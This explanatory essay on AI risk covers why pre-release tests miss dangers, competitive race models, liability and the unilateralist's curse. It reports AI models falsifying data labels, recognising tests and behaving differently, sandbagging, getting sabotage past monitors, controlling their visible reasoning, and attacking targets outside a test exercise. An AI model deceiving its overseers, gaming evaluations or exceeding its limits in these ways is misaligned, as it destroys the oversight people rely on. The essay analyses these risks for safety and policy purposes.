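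They say one prediction that has held up is continuity, the idea that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it can do great damage. The agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, yet the public reacted fiercely. This is real evidence for continuity, but people learn only about the incidents that somebody detects. The known cases would look just as clumsy if other agents had hidden their tracks well.

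In the October interview that De Agostini reports, LeCun said he had "zero" worries about the incidents, because the agents were doing exactly what they had been told to do in horribly designed sandboxes (closed test environments). He called such incidents totally preventable. He is probably right about the sandboxes, but his description of the agents does little to support his case. Nobody told them to attack another company. If they did so because they took the task too literally, they showed the fault that alignment researchers have been warning about, which doesn't require a desire to dominate anyone. LeCun also said that several AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity well enough, which is a reason to worry about preventable accidents.

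Other predictions will take longer to judge. The Census figures so far fit slow economic change, but that forecast spans decades and is only in its second year, so it could hardly have failed yet. A fair test of the prediction about forecasting would compare AI with trained teams on many political questions. No one has yet used AI to attempt a catastrophe, so resilience remains untested at that scale.

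## Whether testing can reveal dangers before release

The four views differ first on how much a competent, honest developer can know about a model before releasing it. OpenAI's policy of releasing in small steps relies on tests to catch the worst dangers and on users to reveal the rest while the harm is still small. Those who fear a sudden catastrophe reply that tests are most likely to miss the worst dangers.

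A tester who sees a model break into a well-defended network even once knows it has that ability, but a model that has behaved well 10,000 times may still do something terrible the next time.

### Failures too rare to find

If a tester runs a model 10,000 times and it never misbehaves, the tester can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in no more than about 3 in 10,000 uses. At that rate, the chance of 10,000 clean runs is (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. For n clean runs, the upper limit is about 3/n. At a billion uses a day, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would mean 300,000 failures daily.

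This is the highest failure rate consistent with the test result, and the true rate could be zero. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, that the test prompts resemble real use, that testers notice every failure, and that the model behaves the same way whether or not it is being tested. Ten thousand variations on fifty scenarios may provide little more information than fifty trials would. However, testers often pick prompts that have caused trouble before, which makes a clean record stronger evidence of safety than the calculation implies.

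OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a failure so rare that a small test would probably miss it. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave models a simulated task that involved labelling data for research on AI welfare. GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had about an 84% chance of seeing no falsified labels. Astra also falsified none in another 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that bad data would do, so even a well-measured failure rate may hold only for one way of wording the task.

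Testers can learn more by looking for near misses. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. They call this the question's elicitation probability. They can often calculate it from the probabilities the model assigns to particular words, without asking the question a million times. They found that the riskiest questions follow a pattern:

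−log Q(n) = c · n^(−k)

Here Q(n) is the elicitation probability that only one question in n exceeds, and c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest questions in the test. Suppose the riskiest question in 100 gets a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest in 1,000 gets one once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this formula it falls by another third with each tenfold increase in the number of questions. The riskiest question in 100,000 would then get a harmful answer about once in 60 tries. A tester who had asked 1,000 questions once each would probably have seen no harmful answers.

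Jones and his co-authors tried this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure, which is imprecise but much better than no forecast. However, the method assumes that real users ask the same sorts of questions as the testers, and that assumption fails when attackers invent a new trick. Attackers can also keep trying. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, estimated that an attacker allowed 15 attempts at hiding malicious instructions in material the model reads would succeed 8.5% of the time against Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

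Companies can also simulate a model's release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes real conversations with an older model, deletes the last answer and has the new model write a replacement. It can then count the faults in the replacements to forecast how often they will occur after release, and later check those forecasts against what happens. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 1.5, so a fault predicted 15 times in 100,000 conversations might really occur 10 times.

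This kind of testing works well for common faults, but it can't measure faults that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. At a billion messages a day, a fault at that rate would still cause about 5,000 failures daily.

Whether this matters depends on the kind of failure. A company can tolerate 5,000 outputs a day that falsely state a calculation was checked, because users will notice some of these errors and the company can correct the model. But if the output contains usable instructions for making a pandemic virus, a single failure might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

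### Abilities that appear unexpectedly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described abilities that were absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. For example, smaller versions of GPT-3 could hardly add three-digit numbers, but performance jumped at 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Researchers could predict how well a model would guess text on average, across a more than ten-million-fold range of scale, but not when it would learn to add.

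Even experts can misjudge why a model fails a test. The largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training method might be the cause. But Google's PaLM later passed the test without a major design change, because it was much larger.

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that such jumps come from how researchers score the models. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the share of fully correct answers goes from 3% to 33% to 77%. The score appears to jump even though the model has improved steadily. When the three researchers gave partial credit for addition, they found gradual, predictable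 progress, according to Quanta Magazine.

Strict scoring explains some of the jumps, but probably not all. Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that it can hide gradual improvement, but they had also found jumps on multiple-choice tests, where models don't have to produce a long answer. A later survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), still describes abrupt improvements on particular tasks as hard to predict from smaller models.

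For safety, an apparent jump in ability that comes from the scoring method can be as bad as a real one, because an attacker needs the whole task to succeed. In the 32-step network attack that AISI uses in its tests, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time, with no second chances, would complete about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it would complete about half. Testers who looked only at completed attacks might be surprised by this increase, while those who measured the individual steps would be able to anticipate it. Schaeffer and his colleagues' argument is therefore encouraging for dangers that testers have already thought of, but it doesn't help with an ability nobody has thought to measure.

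*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this partial predictability is itself risky. Developers keep building bigger models because they are confident that these will be better overall, but they can't say in advance which specific abilities the models will have.

### Gains after the tests are over

A model can also become more capable after testing without any change to its original training. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed improvements of this kind, such as giving a model a search engine. They compared these improvements by calculating the "compute-equivalent gain" of each, which is how many times as much computing power the developer would have needed in training to get the same performance without it.

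| Improvement | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model to work step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| Adding a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on factual, mathematical and date questions | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Generating 100 answers and using a trained checker to pick one | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | About 200 times higher |
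| Running the model as an agent that learns from its mistakes | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |

Most of the improvements Davidson and his colleagues studied were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2024 that spending on the largest training runs was tripling each year, while chips became 1.4 times as cost-effective and algorithms 2.5 times as efficient. At those rates, a fivefold gain equals about eight months of progress. The comparison is rough because more training tends to improve everything, while a calculator improves a model's arithmetic and little else. Davidson's team also relied on other people's published results rather than running their own experiments.

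Such improvements are hard to control because they cost so little. One estimate puts the cost of the computing power used to train GPT-4 at $50 million. An improvement that costs 0.1% of that would be $50,000, which many people who could never train such a model themselves could afford.

The best recent evidence is that GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score jumped when testers changed only the software around it. Products also keep changing after release. On 29 September 2026, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the model's system card with an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

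Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin. Davidson and colleagues suggest adding protections before a model reaches the level of ability that seems dangerous. METR (2024) made a similar recommendation after experiments with agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and added that someone might steal a model's weights and then improve it. The size of the margin is hard to choose because developers can test a model with the best tools they know about, but have to guess how much future tools will improve it.

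### Models that recognise tests

AI models can behave differently if they pick up signs that they are being tested, much as drivers slow down when they spot a police car. Tests may therefore reveal little about how a model usually behaves. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, though the term doesn't have to imply that the model is conscious.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that all six models studied distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones internally. Given a random prompt of each kind, a simple statistical tool that read the models' internal activity could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This doesn't show that the models act on the difference, and the tool may have detected some incidental feature of how people write tests.

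Evidence also suggests that models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which researchers added thoughts about being tested to models' written reasoning, or removed them, and this changed how often the models took covert actions. It also cites findings that models that mention a test often behave more safely.

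Counting how often models mention unprompted that they are being tested is an unreliable way to measure how often they recognize tests. When AISI asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 after each exchange whether it had been in a test, the model identified tests 12.5% of the time. Its successor, Opus 4.6, identified them 45.5% of the time. But the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, which on its own would have suggested that the newer model recognized tests less often.

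How badly could this distort a test? Suppose a model misbehaves at a rate q in ordinary use, recognises a fraction r of tests, and behaves perfectly whenever it does. Testers will then measure a rate of

q × (1 − r).

If tests miss half of a model's dangerous behaviour, the estimated risk will be too low by a factor of two, which is tolerable. If they miss 99.9% of it, the estimate will be too low by a factor of a thousand. The error could be worst for the most serious dangers, because it is hard to build a believable test in which a model could seize control of a data centre.

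Apollo found that Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At Astra's maximum setting, the figure was 50.6%. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw weren't substantial evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. AISI put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises where it seemed to have internet access by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, it went outside the exercise to attack supposed open-source software projects, using tricks such as fake identities. Nobody was harmed, because other AI models simulated everything it touched. Astra often considered that the world might be simulated, so perhaps it would have left real projects alone. But OpenAI also reports that, according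 to AISI, other companies' models had wrongly described real surroundings as simulated before going out of bounds in earlier incidents. A model willing to attack targets it believes are simulated could therefore attack real ones by mistake.

Rehearsing a release with prompts from real conversations makes it harder for a model to recognize that it is being tested. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of rehearsed ones as tests, compared with nearly 100% of traditional tests. Convincing rehearsals are harder to create for agents, because testers have to simulate the files, websites and programs that the agent uses. When OpenAI rehearsed Astra's use as a coding agent, the model showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% when earlier models did the original work.

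### Reasoning that shows less

A frontier model usually writes out its reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Testers can use this reasoning as evidence in addition to what the model does. For example, a model that fails a difficult test may be unable to do the task, or it may be failing on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The two can look the same from the answer alone, but the reasoning may show which one happened.

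OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, that this evidence has become weaker. Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning and is better at controlling what its reasoning contains. When testers told it to avoid detection, it could underperform on purpose without being caught, and it sometimes got sabotage past the company's monitors. Transformer quotes OpenAI as admitting that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

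Astra had much more control over how its reasoning looked than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Testers told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as writing it all in lower case. With chains of thought of about a thousand tokens (fragments of text), GPT-5.5 complied 1.7% of the time and Sol 16.1%, while Astra managed 60.9%. Writing in lower case is harmless, but a model that can choose how its reasoning looks could also make it look innocent.

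OpenAI cautions that most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something, which is different from a model deciding to do so. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning needed for a hard task inside text about something else, so the risk may be limited to tasks it can do without much written reasoning, though that range of tasks has grown a great deal. Monitors that had access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught far more of the sabotage.

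The decline also affects how far outsiders can trust OpenAI's other results. The company rehearsed 54,218 internal coding tasks and flagged seriously misaligned behaviour in 34 of them for Astra, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cites this as evidence that Astra is better aligned, but its monitor relied on the chain of thought to judge what counted as misaligned. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour but only 40% of Astra's, the number of flags would have halved even if Astra misbehaved as often as Sol.

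That is probably not the whole explanation, because Astra also did much better on tests that depended on visible actions. In one, OpenAI gave models nearly impossible hacking problems and left a tempting way to cheat by attacking a system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked it in 55.4% of the runs at maximum effort, and Astra never did. So Astra's behaviour very likely improved, but it is harder to say by how much than if its reasoning had remained as informative as Sol's.

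Future models' reasoning may be even harder to read. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were alarmed by Astra's reported use of looped transformers, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly, letting a model do more work before it writes anything. They worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the idea further. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. It also promises not to accept a further decline in readability beyond some limit unless it has new ways to show that a model is aligned, but it doesn't specify the limit in its overview.

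### What testing has caught

Testing can still reveal dangers before release. Before it released Astra, OpenAI concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Astra was the company's first model to reach the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. OpenAI tightened security around the model, paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules, and strengthened the safeguards for customers. A developer that had skipped the tests might have released the same abilities to the public with weaker safeguards.

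Tests find this sort of danger most easily. OpenAI needed to show that Astra could do something, so a few clear successes were enough, and rare failures hardly mattered. Even if the model had recognised the test, the result would have been valid unless it hid its ability. The main concerns with tests of dangerous abilities are therefore sandbagging, where a model hides what it can do, and tests that are too easy to show the full extent of its ability.

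Predictable trends also help, because a developer that knows roughly how much better its next model will be can prepare safeguards before training ends, even if it can't predict every new skill.

Outside evaluators have found problems that the developer's own tests missed. Astra passed OpenAI's hacking test without attempting to cheat, but AISI wrote a similar scenario and saw attacks in 12% of runs. When AISI changed the instructions to rule out internet access more clearly, the rate fell to 0.4% (2 in 500). OpenAI learned that its clean result didn't generalise and that clearer instructions can greatly reduce attacks. It published AISI's findings alongside its own, and six days after the release it expanded the system card's warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove a model reliable.

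When outside testers find new problems, the release decision should reflect how serious those problems are and whether they are becoming rarer. A critic could object that outsiders will always find something if they look hard enough, but that is a reason to give them more time and access.

### What would count as good enough

A developer could show that its tests work by making predictions that might turn out wrong. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4, when it registered forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour before release and checked them against real use afterwards. If several developers did the same for every major model, and their errors stayed small even for serious faults, people would have good reason to trust tests for reasonably common failures. Outsiders could check some of this work with public data. When OpenAI repeated its method with 100,000 publicly available conversations, its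 estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent data.

Forecasts can't be checked this way if a model hides the failures. To test whether hidden failures can be found, one team could secretly train faults into some models and leave others alone, and a second team could try to tell which were which. Researchers already build models with hidden objectives for experiments. If the second team found all 30 planted faults, it could be 95% confident of missing fewer than about one in ten faults of that kind. The test would be more convincing if the models matched the newest ones in how well they recognise tests and how little their reasoning reveals. Even then, faults that arise naturally might be harder to find than planted ones.

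Developers could also publish the margin they left for later improvements and see whether anyone exceeds it. If outsiders with new tools regularly push models past it within a year, the margin was too small.

There is no track record of catastrophes to check. Bengio and colleagues therefore want developers to make a safety case, a structured argument with claims that others could prove false, instead of treating a model as safe until someone shows otherwise. This is easiest when a model can't do anything catastrophic even with expert help and a generous margin for error, because its tendencies then hardly matter. Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards will hold and that the model will behave well outside tests. OpenAI can no longer argue that Astra is too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks, so its case for release depends on safeguards and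 behavior outside tests, which are what tests measure least well.

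## Whether competition and limited liability lead companies to accept too much risk

Even a developer whose tests worked perfectly might release a model that it knew could cause a catastrophe, because a rival might be about to release something similar and almost all of the harm would fall on people outside the company. If the tests left room for doubt, honest companies would also reach different estimates of the danger, and the one with the lowest estimate would be the most likely to release its model.

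Simple mathematical models can show when competition or limited liability leads companies to take risks that society would refuse, but not how strong these pressures are at a real company.

### Cutting corners to finish first

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Their model works like this:

- Each team has a capability, c, which is its skill at building AI. It is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely.
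- Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first.
- The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. The losers' precautions make no difference.
- Teams have a level of hostility, e, towards each other. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. If e is 0, it doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

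The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. A team that drops all its precautions raises its score by at most 1. If µ is 10, teams usually differ in skill by more than 1, so dropping precautions seldom changes who wins. If µ is close to zero, skill hardly matters and every team ends up taking no precautions.

Suppose two teams, with e = 1 and µ = 2, know each other's capability, which is 1.5 for the leader and 1.2 for its rival. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0.5, and the rival could win by setting its own safety just below 0.7. The leader would then have to cut its safety too, and the rival would cut further, because at e = 1 it gets nothing if the leader succeeds. This stops only when the leader's safety has fallen to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities. The leader's score is then 1.2, which the rival can't beat even with no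 precautions, so the leader wins with a 70% chance of disaster.

More generally, the leader's safety is Δ/e, where Δ is the gap in capability, up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team case, the average chance of disaster over all possible gaps is

∫₀¹ (1 − Δ) × (2 − Δ)/2 dΔ = 5/12,

or about 42%. Here (2 − Δ)/2 is the probability density of a gap of size Δ. If both teams had kept to complete safety, the same team would have won and there would have been no disaster. The trailing team would have been no worse off. But it could have won by breaking such a bargain, so the leader couldn't have relied on it.

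The race is safer when the teams know less about capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the leader can't tell how close its rival is, so it chooses a safety level of c/2, and the chance of disaster falls to 33%. If the teams don't know even their own capability, both choose complete safety. Cutting precautions would raise a team's chance of winning, but it would also risk disaster in the half of races the team would have won anyway. With these numbers, the gain never exceeds the loss.

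The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | All know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually add danger because the best two of five tend to be closer in capability than two teams alone. Each team is also less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own AI riskier. But extra teams can reduce the risk when capability matters a lot and each team knows only its own. If e is 0.5 and µ is 4, the risk falls slightly, from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team rarely beats four others.

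In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought that real AI teams knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies can now compare their AI systems on public benchmarks within days of a release, which moves them towards the more dangerous columns of the table. But the teams in Armstrong's model know exactly how dangerous each choice is, and real companies don't. Publishing test results about an AI system's dangers could therefore reduce the risk, even if publishing how close its capability is to its rivals' increases it.

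The highest figures in the table assume that teams consider a competitor's success as bad as a disaster. Few executives would think so if the disaster were the end of humanity, so for an existential catastrophe e should be close to zero. Lowering e to 0.01 greatly reduces the risk, but with five teams that know everyone's capability, the chance of disaster is still 1.2%. For a disaster that ruins a company without killing its owners, e could be much higher, because their shares might be worth little whether the company lost the race or caused the disaster.

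The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar assumption in their argument about rival nations. Readers on the forum LessWrong questioned the assumption in comments collected under *ai arms race*, suggesting that an AI needs some safety to be of any practical use. They also proposed adding a government regulator to the model.

Both suggestions greatly reduce the risk. If customers like safe products enough to win a team back half the ground it loses by being careful, the effect is the same as doubling µ, and the risk with two well-informed teams falls from 42% to 23%. It falls by the same amount if the winner has to give the loser a third of its gains, because that lowers e from 1 to 0.5. A regulator that made both teams keep their safety level at 0.5 or above would cut the risk further, to 11%. The trailing team could no longer drop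 all its precautions, so the leader could stay ahead while keeping its safety level far above the legal minimum.

Customers can reward a company only for safety they can observe. If a company's agent deletes a client's files, the company will hear about it the same day and may lose the contract. But nobody can tell from using a product that it has a 0.1% chance of contributing to a catastrophe, and a buyer who could tell would bear only a tiny part of the harm. Commercial pressure therefore improves everyday reliability much more than it reduces catastrophic risk. It helps with both when the same fault, such as an agent ignoring the limits of its task, causes both everyday failures and catastrophic risk.

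### Harm the company can't pay for

A company with no rivals could still take too much risk. Suppose it is worth $1 trillion and its AI has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $50 trillion of harm. The most its owners can lose is the company, because limited liability protects the rest of their property from victims' claims. Suppose also that a safety measure costing $5 billion a year would halve the chance of that harm.

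| Per year | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the measure | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| Expected loss the measure prevents | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Cost of the measure | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| Net result of paying for it | Gains $20 billion | Loses $4.5 billion |

In general, if a disaster would cause harm H, and a measure costs k and lowers the chance of the disaster by q, society should want the measure when qH > k. A company worth W, where W is less than H, gains from it only when qW > k. Here H is 50 times W, so the company would turn down measures whose benefit to society is up to 50 times their cost.

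A court can't collect money that a company doesn't have, so a company that could do more harm than it can pay for has too little reason to take care. The economist Steven Shavell named this the judgment-proof problem. Such a company also has too little reason to buy insurance, since its premiums would cover losses that would otherwise fall on the victims.

The $1 trillion in the example is a realistic value for a leading developer. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* relayed a report that Anthropic's planned public offering could value the company at $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion. Shareholders would lose the full value of their shares in a catastrophe, so $1 trillion is the right number for the company's incentives. Victims would get far less, and the company's cash and short-term investments are a better guide to how much. Anthropic had about $132 billion of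 these in the middle of 2026, according to company figures that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. That is less than 0.3% of $50 trillion.

The incentive weakens when a company is in trouble. If its value fell to $100 billion, the same 0.1% risk would cost its owners only $0.1 billion a year on average, although the danger to everyone else would be unchanged. AI companies could get into this position quickly. Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion by the end of September 2026, nearly all of it on computing, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and it must make many of the payments even if demand disappoints. A company in trouble would need revenue more urgently, while its owners would have less to lose from taking risks to get it.

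The calculation considers only the value of a company's shares and leaves out that the people who run it have lives and families. This gives them a strong reason to avoid human extinction, but a weaker one to prevent a disaster on another continent. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of a company's products that the company doesn't capture. If the $5 billion measure delayed products that were worth more than $20 billion to customers beyond their price, society would be better off without the measure too.

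A company can also adopt rules that let it put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American law requires before a company first sells shares to the public, describes Anthropic as a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, which is to develop AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company can choose most of the board. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters through a special share that pays them nothing.

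This legally protects Anthropic's directors if they spend the $5 billion, but doesn't require them to. Outsiders who thought the directors had struck the balance badly couldn't sue to enforce it, because under Delaware law only shareholders can. thezvi adds that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. Much therefore depends on how the founders judge the danger.

The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed making companies pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose the carelessness in the example also causes a survivable accident in one year out of ten. If the company had to pay $500 billion each time, it would expect to lose $50 billion a year, the same as society's expected loss from the catastrophe.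 A measure that halved both risks would then save the company $25 billion a year, so it would spend the $5 billion.

A penalty of $500 billion would be hard to impose. If the accident did $100 million of damage, the penalty would be 5,000 times as large, and the US Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the compensation. The court would also have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, which experts can't agree on. And the method works only if the danger causes smaller accidents first, because a developer would never pay damages for a model that behaves well until it can cause a catastrophe.

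Weil also favours compulsory insurance and strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it took reasonable care. An insurer would have money at stake, and so a reason to inspect the developer's precautions. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. A $100 billion policy would cover 0.2% of the harm in the example. It could still be worth requiring, because the insurer's inspectors might find faults that lead to both small and large accidents.

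### The most optimistic company decides

Companies might misjudge a risk even if they cared about everyone equally. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg use the term "unilateralist's curse" for a precise form of Hendrycks and colleagues' point that the least cautious group decides for everyone. It applies when any member of a group can take a step that affects everyone and that the others can't undo, such as publishing a model's weights.

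Suppose that releasing a certain kind of model would be bad for the world, with a true value of −1. Ten companies each estimate the value, and their errors are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. Each releases the model if its own estimate is above zero. One company has about a 16% chance of making that mistake. The chance that at least one of the ten makes it is

1 − Φ(1)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.841¹⁰ ≈ 82%,

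where Φ(1) is the chance that a single company's error is less than 1. Nobody in this example is greedy or careless, and the average company gets the answer right. But the most optimistic of the ten will, on average, put the value at about +0.5.

Real companies are unlikely to make independent errors, since they use similar tests, read the same research and hire each other's staff. They could also share their estimates and follow the average instead of each deciding alone. The table gives the chance that at least one company releases the model under each arrangement.

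| Companies' errors | Each decides alone | All follow the average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 82% | 0.08% |
| Correlated (0.5) | 54% | 9% |
| Identical | 16% | 16% |

When companies make similar judgements, a single outlier poses less danger, but each company also learns less from consulting the others. If ten companies all trust the same faulty test, they will reach the same wrong conclusion.

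Following the average estimate is better than giving every company a veto. If the release were good for the world, with a value of +1, and all ten companies had to approve it, there would be an 82% chance that at least one wrongly blocked it. But honest estimates are hard to get. A company that is behind could exaggerate the danger of a rival's model, and the leader could play down the danger of its own. Competition authorities might also object if the biggest companies agreed among themselves which products to sell. An independent body could collect the estimates instead, but companies would have to trust it with their secrets and accept its decision.

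Competition makes the curse worse. Once the most optimistic company has gone ahead with a release, the others may decide that waiting would now protect little, even if they still think the release was a mistake.

Selection also affects who works at these companies. People who think that building frontier AI is indefensible are unlikely to apply for a job doing it, and some employees who come to think so will leave. This favours people who believe that their own company makes things better, which they can believe while being very worried about AI. Nolan notes that Dario Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%.

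### The wish for a reassuring answer

In the ten-company example, estimates are as likely to be too pessimistic as too optimistic. Motivated reasoning, the tendency to scrutinize evidence less when it supports a conclusion one wants, could push them all in the same direction. If it raised every company's estimate by 0.5, the chance that at least one releases the harmful model would rise from 82% to over 97%. Following the average estimate would fail about 6% of the time instead of 0.08%, because averaging reduces only the errors that differ between companies.

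The psychologist Ziva Kunda argued that people engaged in motivated reasoning reach the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that seems reasonable to them. Evidence about AI risk is often ambiguous enough to allow this. For example, when a model behaves well in a test but may have recognised that it was being tested, a manager who wants to release it can still make a reasonable case for doing so.

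In a series of experiments, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues gave pairs of people the same file on a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and asked them to predict what a judge would award. People playing the injured man predicted higher awards than people playing the defendant, even though they were rewarded for accuracy. The gap shrank when participants read the file before learning which side they were on. A company always knows that the model it is assessing is its own, but it could decide, before seeing any test results, which ones would stop a release. It could also give the release decision to people whose pay doesn't depend on the launch.

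There is much less evidence from inside the companies. *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, describes video testimonies from current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind researchers. They said the companies celebrate people who build new models more than people who urge caution. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI until 2024, said that before she left it was becoming harder to influence the direction of the technology. Palisade Research, a safety nonprofit, collected the testimonies from people who wanted to voice their concerns, so the testimonies can't show how common such experiences are. But the conditions they describe would encourage motivated reasoning, since the staff who look hardest for problems would get less credit.

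Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both companies, told Reuters that AI companies are "overplaying" how far the problem is purely one of coordination. The claim that everybody would slow down if everybody else did is convenient for a company that wants to continue, but the race model shows that it can still be true. Critics of the companies have motives too. Someone who has spent twenty years warning of disaster, or who raises money from people who fear one, may find ambiguous evidence more convincing than it is.

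### What Anthropic tells its investors

Investors can sue a company that hides important risks when selling them shares. Anthropic's share-offering documents are therefore a useful record of the risks the company recognises, although the threat of lawsuits also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies preparing to sell shares commonly disclose many risks. Even so, Anthropic's list is unusually long. It takes up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX, which owns the AI company xAI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

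Anthropic warns that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and says people within the company share this concern. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work or introduce flaws into its successors. Anthropic adds that it may become less able to measure alignment as models get better at concealing their objectives. AI might also advance faster than the company can evaluate new models and make them safe.

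Anthropic describes release decisions as judgement calls. It can't guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate or that it will correctly identify which abilities to restrict, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. These statements show that the company is aware of the risk. But the warnings journalists have reported from its S-1 filing don't include probabilities, so they do little to show whether Anthropic underestimates the risk. thezvi, who read the filing closely, thinks it understates the danger considerably and mentions existential risk only briefly.

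The commercial passages are more informative about incentives. Anthropic says its success depends in large part on continuing to develop the most advanced models. It also acknowledges that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with rivals that don't adopt similar limits, as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports. This is the trade-off between safety and speed in the race model. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, and it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. (It did delay training one powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.)

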